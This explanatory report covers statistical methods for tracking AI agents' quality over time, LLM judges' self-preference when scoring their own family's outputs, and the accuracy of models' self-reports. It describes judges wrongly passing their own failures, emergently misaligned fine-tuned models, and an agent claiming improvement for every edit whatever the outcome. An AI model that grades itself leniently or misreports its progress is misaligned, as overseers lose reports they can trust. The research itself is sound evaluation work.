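The correction can change a conclusion. After a software release on 12 April, the interviewing agent's index was 0.20 higher in the next two batches than in the two before. Treating the recordings as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.008, which is normally strong evidence, but clustering them by batch gives 0.29. Zhang and Esposito trust neither figure because no test works well with four batches. They use the difference in the index only to compare releases by how large that difference is.

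Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are as few as 13 or 14 batches, so Zhang and Esposito repeated their trend tests with a wild cluster bootstrap. This method fits a model with no trend, multiplies the residuals in each batch by a random number drawn for that batch, and refits the trend. Repeating this 999 times shows how often chance alone produces a slope at least as steep as the observed one. The *p*-value was 0.002 for the index, so its upward trend remained statistically significant. For critical failures it was 0.19. Their raw rate had fallen by 1.2 percentage points a month, a decline that looked statistically significant, but after adjusting for reviewers the researchers could not distinguish it from chance.

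With only six batches, a company can instead fit the line to the six averages. The scatter of the averages around the line then includes any shocks. Six points give only a rough estimate of that scatter, so a 95% interval should extend 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. With a standard error of 0.027, the interval is ±0.074 per month, so the company could easily miss a real improvement of 0.05 a month.

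### Steps and slopes

Agents often change on the day of a release and stay the same until the next one. A fitted line turns such a step into a gradual trend. If six monthly scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the line rises by 0.077 a month. It predicts a score of 0.57 three months later, although nothing suggests that the score will move from 0.3.

The interviewing agent's improvement looks more like steps. Zhang and Esposito estimated that its state typically moved by 0.075 standard deviations in a week. They then allowed a jump of any size at each of the three releases, expecting the estimate for the other weeks to fall. It was 0.086, so the releases explained almost none of the movement. The largest jump, 0.34, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. The April release may have had a delayed effect, someone may have changed the agent without recording it,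 or the applicants may have been different. The jump is also somewhat smaller when estimated from Reviewer A's own scores.

When the researchers also allowed for this jump, the estimated movement in the remaining weeks was zero, though the confidence interval still extended to 0.151 a week. The result is suggestive, but they had picked out the jump because it was large, and removing the largest movement from any series makes the rest look calmer. Any search for a step needs the same caution, because the biggest gap among a dozen possible dates will often look impressive by chance. Release dates that the company recorded beforehand don't have this problem.

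A straight line can also miss a change of direction. The smoothed rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. A monthly trend hides the six bad weeks in spring, which a manager would most want to know about.

The choice of statistical model affects what a company can infer about the future. The rise of 0.53 is good evidence that the agent scored better in August than in March. It is weaker evidence that the agent tends to improve, because a state that moved randomly by 0.075 a week would have drifted up or down by about 0.33 over those 19 weeks. A company should therefore report any forecast with a wider margin of error than the change between two dates.

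### How long an evaluation stays useful

An evaluation becomes less informative as the agent's state moves. If *P₀* is the variance of the estimate just after a batch and *q* is the weekly variance of the state's movement, the variance after *s* weeks is *P₀* + *qs*. Let *D* be the smallest change that matters to the company. The uncertainty reaches that size when *P₀* + *qs* = *D*², so

*s* = (*D*² − *P₀*)/*q*

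With *D* = 0.3, *P₀* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.016 per week, the useful life is (0.09 − 0.01)/0.016, or five weeks. A perfect evaluation, with *P₀* = 0, would last only 5.6 weeks, so scoring more outputs adds little here. Halving *q* would extend the life to ten weeks, which a company could achieve by pinning its model version and controlling its settings.

The cut-off is lenient. After five weeks, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the state differs from the estimate by more than 0.3. A company that wants to keep this chance below 5% would have to evaluate again in less than a week.

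Zhang and Esposito set *D* at 0.20, the size of the change at the April release, and used the movement that releases didn't explain. They also estimated a useful life of about five weeks, with an interval from one week to 21. That interval is too wide for setting a schedule, and the estimate depends heavily on the jump in late May. Their model counts any shock to a single batch as movement of the agent, which would make the useful life look too short. Other agents will have different values of *q*, so the method transfers better than the five-week estimate.

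How often to evaluate depends on money as well. Suppose each batch costs *c*, batches come every *h* weeks, and the weekly loss from acting on a wrong estimate is κ times the square of the error. If sampling error is small, the average weekly cost is *c*/*h* + κ*qh*/2, and the cheapest interval is

*h* = √(2*c*/(κ*q*))

With *c* = $400, κ = $5,000 and *q* = 0.016, the company should evaluate about every three weeks. If the agent's state moves twice as fast, the interval shortens to just over two weeks. Model judges reduce *c*, which makes more frequent batches worthwhile. Zhang and Esposito could not calculate the interval for micro1 because they had no figure for κ. The company should also run a separate batch for each release, since it knows the dates in advance.

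### Testing many rubric items

Testing many rubric items raises the risk of a false alarm, as does checking anchor scores repeatedly. With nine independent items and the usual 5% threshold, the risk of at least one false alarm is 37%.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The analyst ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 0.05/9, the second below 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and keeps the expected share of false findings among those accepted to about 5%. The analyst finds the largest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/9 and accepts the findings ranked 1 to *k*.

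In the interviewing study, five of the nine families seemed to improve before correction for multiple comparisons. Four remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and only conversation structure did after Holm's. Reviewers found a fault in conversation structure in 63% of interviews at the start and 23% at the end. The other three families that passed Benjamini–Hochberg need more caution. For example, audio faults rose to 4.8% of interviews around the end of May and disappeared by July, so their downward trend mostly reflects the end of a temporary problem. Four families showed no trend, but in three of them at least 98% of recordings already had full marks, which left almost no room to improve.

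Combining the items into one index avoids running multiple tests, but the index can hide serious failures. After the April release, the interviewing agent's index rose even though critical failures increased by 4.7 percentage points. A company can choose two or three main measures before looking at the data, including at least one for serious failures, and treat the remaining items as leads to investigate.

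No correction helps when the rubric leaves out a problem. On a test version of the interviewing agent, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 between spring and early summer, while the index fell by only 0.13 and eight of the nine family scores stayed at 0.92 or higher out of 1. One reviewer did almost all of this scoring, so a change of reviewers can't explain the drop. A judge's rubric should also include one question about the output as a whole, which can show when the detailed items have missed something.

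## Whether a model grades its own past outputs fairly

Companies often build an agent and its judge on the same family of models, as Anthropic does when Claude models score Claude's work. This creates a risk of self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. An archive usually holds outputs from several model versions, and if the judge favours some versions more than others, the scores can show a trend even when behaviour hasn't changed.

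### Separating self-preference from good judgement

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right, because that answer may be the best. A judge can also favour itself and still rank another model first. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 graded agents that handled simulated customer complaints and scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly above itself, but an unbiased judge might have put DeepSeek further ahead.

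To measure self-preference, researchers need a reference that doesn't depend on the judge. Some tasks have an objective one, such as whether a program passes a test. Human labels cover more tasks but cost more. Without either, researchers can use judges from other model families, but a disagreement between judges doesn't show which of them is wrong.

They also have to allow for general leniency. A judge that scores everything half a point too high will do the same to its own outputs, and this isn't self-preference. Subtracting its error on other models' outputs removes it:

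self-preference = (judge − reference, on its own outputs) − (judge − reference, on other models' outputs)

For example, a judge might give its own outputs an average score of 8.0 where human raters give them 7.2, and give other models' outputs 6.9 where the raters give them 6.6. The judge overrates its own outputs by 0.8 points and other models' outputs by 0.3 points, so its self-preference is 0.5 points.

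### Grading against criteria that a program can check

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether self-preference disappears when the judge only has to answer factual questions about an output. Twelve models served as both authors and judges: three sizes of Gemma 3, three sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The judges assessed whether an output met one criterion at a time. Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. Others came from LiveCodeBench, where the judges decided whether programs for 177 problems would pass each of 5,685 tests.

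The researchers knew the correct verdict in every case, so they could count how often a judge marked a failed output as passing. The table gives this rate for seven of the judges on LiveCodeBench. "Relatives" are the other tested models from the judge's family, and the rates in their column are calculated from ratios in the paper.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Relatives' failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed |
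|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 27% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 69% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6% | 9% | 8% |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to excuse its own failures as those of unrelated models. This is partly because GPT-5 fails few tests, and a strong model's mistakes tend to be hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that GPT-5 and another strong model had both failed, the ratio fell but was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

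The result may come from repeated errors rather than a bias towards the model's own style. A model that misinterprets a problem when it writes a program may misinterpret it again when it judges the program, and so approve its own mistake. The ratio can't separate these two causes. Either way, some versions' outputs receive scores that are too high, which matters more for a trend than the cause does.

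The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. GPT-5 failed just 32 instructions and wrongly marked seven of them as passed, so the confidence interval for its ratio of 1.47 is wide, from 0.48 to 2.53.

### Self-recognition, length and familiarity

A judge might favour its own outputs because it recognises them. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine judges with downloadable weights whether they had written each output, then compared the outputs they recognised with those they didn't. On LiveCodeBench, the judges' combined ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09) and on HealthBench, a set of health conversations (1.01 and 0.78). A distinctive coding style could lead a judge both to recognise a program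 and to approve of it, so recognition may not be the cause.

The ratio also rose with output length on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, but not on IFEval. Across all 12 judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. On HealthBench it rose from 0.96 to 1.10.

Judges may also favour their own outputs because the text is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and models usually have low perplexity on their own text. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when a judge compares its own outputs with equally predictable ones from other models. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench,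 so familiarity doesn't explain all of the self-preference.

These findings suggest how a judge could favour one release of an agent more than another. The newer release might, for example, write longer answers or have a style closer to the judge's own.

### Two medical studies without an answer key

HealthBench includes criteria, such as tone, that no program can check. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as the reference. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overscored its own answers by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. But Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of unrelated models' failures. Self-preference was stronger for criteria on some subjects, including emergency referrals.

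*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of recent judges. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other criteria, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers came in random order without the models' names.

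The researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing well does not in itself make a model appear to favour its own work. The first two columns of figures below are derived from the study's results on how often each model ranked its own answer above a rival's.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Places gained | Its score minus other judges' score |
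|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. For Claude Opus 5 the difference was only one place, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them any higher. This measure can therefore understate self-preference in a model that writes strong answers.

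A negative value in the last column is poor evidence that a model is hard on itself, because the raw score difference, unlike the self-preference formula above, doesn't subtract the model's general strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own 0.09 lower. But Terra also ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its rivals, so it is probably a strict scorer in general and marks other models' answers down even more.

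The same happened when the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. Ansari and colleagues had the judges score each consultation after two, four, six and eight turns. Claude Opus 5 scored its own consultations 0.53 points lower than the other judges did after two turns, and 0.14 lower after eight. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference shrank from 0.48 to 0.10. Terra scored its own 0.36 points lower after two turns but 0.08 higher after eight. At every length, all eight judges still ranked their own consultations higher than the other judges did, but by only 0.53 to 0.62 places on average.

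Those shifts can mislead anyone who tracks raw scores. If an agent's conversations became longer over a year, a judge like Terra could score them more generously relative to other judges, even though neither the agent's model nor the judge had changed.

The study has no medical standard to check the scores against, because doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers. Judges that agree with one another may therefore share a mistake, and a model that ranks its own answer higher may sometimes be right. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judge scored each answer only once.

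### Same-family preference in customer-service agents

Bodhwani and colleagues measured how much a judge favours agents built on its own model family in GAUGE, their audit of customer-service agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored the 25 agents, some of which were built on Claude. GPT-5.5 was stricter by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. To correct for this, the researchers calculated how much higher Opus scored the Claude agents than GPT-5.5 did, then subtracted the corresponding gap for the other agents. The result was 0.75 points, and 0.67 when the judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

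They attribute the gap to the Claude judges. But the subtraction would give the same result if GPT-5.5 scored Claude agents too low or agents from its own family too high. The gap shows that the Claude and GPT-5.5 judges score the two families differently, but measuring how much each contributes to the difference would require an outside standard.

The two judges still ranked the agents similarly. Their rankings correlated at 0.92, and the Opus ranking closely matched the agents' success at their tasks. The agents varied so much in ability that a bonus of 0.75 rarely changed their order. Successive versions of one agent are usually much closer in ability, so these stable rankings are little evidence that a trend would be reliable. Among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, Opus scored the less successful agent higher in 31% of cases, and GPT-5.5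 did so in 39%.

### How common self-preference is

In *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They had 11 open-weight models, including some from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5, Pixtral and Ministral lines, regrade every conversation against a correct answer. After adjusting for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, they found that every model still favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model.

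*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' preferences with those of human raters. The 12 judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. A judge showed self-preference if it favoured answers from its own model family more than both the human raters and unrelated judges did. This happened in nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model that wrote answers, most clearly for naturalness and overall quality.

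Self-preference seems common, but the studies' results conflict on whether every judge has it. Differences between tasks probably explain some of this. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own failures more often than other models' failures on LiveCodeBench, but less often on HealthBench.

The ratio also depends on the comparison models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 0.90 on HealthBench when Pombal and colleagues compared it with all unrelated models, and 1.13 when they used only models of similar quality. With the same change, Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95.

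Two measures can disagree about whether a model favours itself, even on the same outputs. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Scout wrongly passed 25% of its own failures and 31% of other models', so its error rates suggest it graded itself more strictly. But its total score for itself was still 2.6 points too high after allowing for its general leniency, because it failed far more criteria than most of the other models and so had more failures to pass wrongly. A company that tracks average scores should measure self-preference in average scores, since a ratio of error rates can point in the wrong direction.

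### What self-preference does to a trend

If a judge adds the same amount to every output's score, that amount cancels when a company subtracts one period's average from another's, but a bias that depends on the model's version does not. For instance, if Opus 4.8 favoured all Claude agents by exactly 0.75 points, it could still correctly measure the change from one Claude agent to the next.

A hypothetical archive holds outputs from an old and a new version of one model, and each version's outputs deserve an average score of 7.0. When either version acts as the judge, it adds 0.3 points to its own outputs and nothing to the other version's.

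| Judge | Old outputs | New outputs | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.3 |
| Old version | 7.3 | 7.0 | −0.3 |
| Unbiased judge | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

The new version's scores show an improvement and the old version's scores show a decline, even though nothing has changed. A company that re-scores its archive with each new release of its own model would tend to overstate its progress, while one that keeps the first release as its judge would tend to understate it. The direction of the error also reverses if the new version grades its own generation more harshly, as Maverick did with health criteria.

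If quality really has changed, the two judges report

- new version's estimate = true change + new version's self-preference
- old version's estimate = true change − old version's self-preference

If neither version scores its own outputs more harshly than the other's, the true change lies between the two versions' estimates. For example, if the old version's estimate is a rise of 0.1 and the new version's is 0.7, the true rise is the midpoint, 0.4, when both favour their own outputs equally. This assumes that the judges have no other errors that depend on which version they are scoring. An old judge that misses a newer agent's subtle mistakes, for example, would overestimate the improvement, so the true change could be smaller than its estimate.

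Switching to another vendor's model can cause a larger error. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 as its judge throughout and moves its coding agent from an unrelated model to GPT-5. If both agents fail 10% of tests and GPT-5 marks failures as passes at the LiveCodeBench rates, the company will record a failure rate of 9.8% before the switch and 6.2% after it. The agent will seem to have improved by 3.6 percentage points.

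With pass-or-fail scores, a judge's leniency does not cancel completely between two dates, even if it always passes the same share of failures. If the GPT-5 agent's true failure rate fell from 10% to 5%, a judge that marked 38% of its failures as passes would record a fall from 6.2% to 3.1%. This would correctly show that failures had halved, but the recorded drop would be 3.1 percentage points instead of 5.

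### Whether the bias differs between versions

The studies offer only indirect evidence on this question. In the LiveCodeBench results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 excused its own failures only slightly more often than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, so switching between these two agents would distort the trend only slightly. GPT-5 excused 38% of its own failures and 22% of GPT-oss-120B's. GPT-oss-120B also excused GPT-5's failures more often than its own, so using either model as the judge would exaggerate GPT-5's advantage. However, the models in each pair differ in size or purpose and may not behave like successive generations.

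Mikhailov and colleagues come closer to comparing generations. The answers in their study came from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the judges included GPT-5, so some of the preference they found was probably for older models from the same family. If newer judges favour all earlier generations as much as their own, the bias will cancel, but we can't tell whether they do from a count of nine combinations out of 12.

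Self-preference can also change with a judge's settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no self-preference on IFEval at its default setting, with a ratio of 0.98. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, its ratio was about 1.6, even though its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. But a company that turned on reasoning to make its judge more accurate might also increase the judge's self-preference.

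None of these studies had successive generations of one model family grade one another's outputs to see whether the trend depended on the judge. Teja and colleagues used two generations of Qwen as judges, but only to test how each model graded itself. Qwen 3.5 122B gained more places than Qwen 3.8 27B in the medical study, but the older model was also much larger. GAUGE's figure of 0.75 is an average over the Claude agents, so it can't show whether Opus 4.8 favours recent agents over older ones.

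### Hiding the author and using several families

Hiding the models' names is easy, and sensible for other reasons, but it does little to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the same answers to 200 of the medical questions with and without the names. The judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when the names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when they were shown.

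Adding judges from other families reduces the bias. If one of five judges adds 0.3 points to the new outputs and the other four are fair, the average is only 0.06 too high. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B reduced the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20 to 4.2. The panel still excused GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models, and it excused Gemma's and Llama's failures relatively rarely.

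A panel of judges, like an outdated judge, may miss more mistakes as an agent gets stronger. It would then overstate the agent's improvement, even if no judge favoured models from its own family.

Studies differ on how much panels of judges improve accuracy. In the image study, the majority vote of 11 judges matched human verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the five best judges predicted human preferences no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. In GAUGE, averaging two Claude and two GPT judges put 27 of 87 closely matched pairs of agents in the wrong order, the same number as the best single judge. The judges in the image study had a correct answer to compare with, so their errors may have been mostly isolated slips, which a vote can correct, rather than mistakes shared by most of the judges,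 which it can't.

The panel of judges has to be the same in every period. Excluding the family of the model that wrote the outputs each time, to make the judging fairer, would let differences in the judges' strictness distort the trend. For a long series, it is better to choose judges from families that have never supplied the agent. Even these may not be fully independent, because vendors sometimes train models on other models' outputs. According to Pombal and colleagues, how to measure that kind of relatedness is an open question.

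### Scoring every period with every judge

A company that has to use its own family of models as judges can have each available version score a random sample of outputs from every period. For each pair of versions, it can compare the estimates from the old and new judges, as in the example of 0.1 and 0.7. With four versions and 500 short outputs from each, this takes 8,000 scores, which would cost about $12 at the price Li paid for a strong judge.

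When two versions of a model each grade both sets of outputs, the four average scores aren't enough to separate a change in quality from self-preference. The scores depend on five unknowns: the quality of each set of outputs, the difference in the judges' general strictness, and each judge's preference for its own outputs. An outside judge supplies the missing information if it treats both versions alike. Without one, the company can report the range between the two judges' estimates of the change. If both judges' scores show an improvement, self-preference alone is unlikely to explain it.

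Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a judge chose between two outputs than when it scored each one against a rubric. The company should therefore avoid asking its newest model whether the old or the new output is better. They also found less self-preference on IFEval after removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed. The company could have people check the criteria that produce such disagreements.

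### Human labels and direct tests

If a company collects human labels in each period to correct its judge's other errors, the same labels also correct for self-preference. Suppose people score 200 random outputs from each of two periods, and the differences between their scores and the judge's have a standard deviation of one point. The estimated change in the judge's average error then has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1 points, which is small enough to detect a false improvement of 0.3 points.

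Labellers need to know whether the agent completed the customer's task. Three people in the GAUGE study rated 150 customer-service conversations without knowing the outcome. The agent had failed to complete the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Their ratings may have fairly measured how pleasant the agent was to deal with, but correcting a judge to match them would not have made it better at recognising success.

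A company should use software instead of a model to check any criterion that software can check. GPT-5 showed its most extreme self-preference on questions about whether a program would pass a test, and running the program would answer those questions.

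## Whether a model's reports about its own behaviour and progress are accurate

A company that wants to know how its agent behaves could also ask it. Asking takes little effort, and the agent might mention a problem that no rubric covers. Its answer is a self-report, a statement about its own behaviour that it makes without grading a record. The agent may have only what it learned in training to base that answer on, whereas a model that grades stored outputs has the evidence in its prompt, even if it favours its own work.

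Agents also judge their own progress during a task. For instance, an agent might decide that a change to a website has worked and move on. The agent can reread everything it has done so far, but the conversation may not contain the result that matters, such as how many visitors signed up.

### Comparing what a model predicts with what it does

To test self-reports, researchers ask a model what it would do, then run it and compare its prediction with what it does. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs two pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer to 622 in all ten trials, GPT-5.5 in nine and Claude Opus 4.7 in three.

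The researchers separately showed each model both versions and asked whether its answer would differ. All three said no and explained that they would trust the arithmetic. Only a change in the most common answer counts as a difference, so Opus was right and the other two were wrong.

The benchmark has nine tasks of this kind:

| What the model has to do | Form of answer | Dummy predictor |
|---|---|---|
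| Say whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no | Most common answer |
| Choose which of three edits, or which of three parts of the prompt, affects its answer most | A, B or C | Most common answer |
| Estimate how likely an edit is to change its answer, how likely it is to be correct, how confident it said it was, or how often a feature such as a loop appears in its output | 0 to 1 | Average value |
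| Predict its full output, or write an edit that would change its answer | Text | Score of zero |

The last column is needed because always predicting the most common outcome can give a high raw score, just as never flagging anything can when misbehaviour is rare. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which uses the model's overall pattern of behaviour but ignores the individual question. The difference, which they call skill, is 0 at chance level, meaning the dummy predictor's score, and can't exceed 1.

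They tested 18 models on questions about maths, code, safety and social bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average skill of 0.147. This figure may be too high, because the dummy predictor always scores zero on the two tasks with text answers, so any partly correct prediction or successful edit counts as skill. To show how much this matters, the table gives the average skill of three of the smaller models before and after training, on all nine tasks and on the seven without text answers.

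| Model | Nine tasks | Seven tasks | Share of raw-score gain due to more accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 → 0.092 | −0.104 → 0.000 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 → 0.120 | −0.013 → −0.002 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 → 0.127 | −0.027 → −0.001 | 38% |

The training rewarded accurate self-reports on examples from about 100 other datasets. The rest of the gain came from the models learning to reply in the required format, because an unreadable reply gets the lowest possible score. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B often ran out of space while reasoning and never answered.

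On the seven tasks, training raised the models' average score only to that of a rule that ignores the question. The models did somewhat better at choosing which of three edits would affect their answers most, with skill scores between 0.07 and 0.11. The scoring is a little harsh because the researchers ran each prompt only once for the 18-model comparison, so a model that correctly estimated a 20% chance of changing its answer could not get full marks.

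An accurate self-report doesn't show that a model has special access to its own workings. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one of the tasks, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did (0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behaviour, and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's). A company may sometimes learn as much by asking a stronger model to predict what its agent would do as by asking the agent itself.

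Some errors suggest that a model reports what its prompt calls for. Opus 4.7 received a puzzle with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It named this instruction as the part of the prompt that most affected its answer, although it had ignored the instruction in all five trials. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But an agent that describes its instructions this way could give the same self-report before and after it stops following them.

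### Self-descriptions after harmful and corrective training

A self-report could be inaccurate at any one time and still move in the right direction when behaviour changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1, training them further on a small dataset of either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers then trained the harmful models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

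At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 provocative prompts. A GPT-4.1 judge scored ten responses to each prompt, and only the most harmful one counted. They also had the models describe themselves, without showing them any examples of their behaviour. The models chose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", rated themselves on scales, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to 0.

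| Average of three model sizes | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: measured harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose when the models became harmful and fell after the corrective training. Across all 15 models, including the originals, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is good evidence that self-reports can respond to a large change in behaviour.

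A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is not evidence that the self-ratings measure the size of the change. After corrective training, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell by 39%, but their self-ratings fell by 77%. For the code models, measured harmfulness fell by 38% and self-ratings by 36%, so no single conversion factor would work for both. The self-ratings also got the order wrong in one comparison, since after corrective training the trivia models were more harmful than the code models but rated themselves less harmful.

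Most of the discrepancy comes from the smaller models. The corrective training worked well on the full-size trivia model, whose harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The average harmfulness of the mini and nano versions fell only from about 0.67 to about 0.56, yet their self-ratings can't have averaged much more than 0.2 afterwards. A company relying on those ratings would have thought the problem was largely fixed.

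Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured harmfulness. A model that gives one harmful response in ten scores high on harmfulness when only the worst response counts, but it could reasonably describe itself as mostly harmless. The form of the question also matters, as the trivia models rated themselves as more harmful when they chose between two words than when they gave a number.

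The experiment also does not show how the models arrived at their self-ratings. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful without any introspection. Ordinary training could likewise change how an agent talks about itself without changing how it treats customers. Vaugrante and colleagues also warn that a model capable of deception might misreport its behaviour, and they recommend using self-reports only to supplement behavioural tests.

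### Agents that judge their own progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) describe a pilot in which an agent repeatedly edited a web application to attract more sign-ups. A program simulated visitors and counted how many signed up. The count depended on four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps it took to sign up, and how long the text was. The agent had no access to this program.

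The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit:

- Under the agent's own verdict, the system kept any edit for which the agent had changed files and given a reason.
- A stronger model read the files, the edit and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject the edit unless there was evidence for it.
- An external check kept the edit only if simulated sign-ups rose.

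The system undid rejected edits. Each arrangement ran three times, with six edits per run.

| | Agent's own verdict | Stronger judge | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted edits that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Share accepted of edits that brought no gain | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share accepted of edits that helped | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Final sign-ups (33.3 at the start) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

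Park and Choi point out that the external check's rate of accepting edits that brought no gain is zero by definition, since it accepts only edits that raise sign-ups. The rates for the other two arrangements were measured, but on 18 edits each. The agent itself accepted all 18, of which ten (56%) brought no gain. The stronger judge accepted nine, of which four (44%) brought no gain, and the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. The judge rejected six of the ten edits that brought no gain, but also three of the eight that helped, which is hard to distinguish from guessing in such a small sample.

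The agent claimed an improvement for all 54 edits across the three arrangements, so its claims were useless for deciding which edits to keep. Its task was to increase sign-ups, and it had to justify each edit before seeing any result, which made its claims closer to predictions than to reports of progress. The pilot doesn't show how well an agent would judge its progress if asked to look for failures.

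The stronger judge also had a nearly impossible task, because it could read the page but had no way to know how the simulated visitors would react. For example, it accepted a new headline section and a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. The same edit might have helped with different simulator settings. In another case, the judge rejected the removal of email verification because it would let in unverified users. That edit gained seven sign-ups in the simulator, but many companies would reject it for the same reason.

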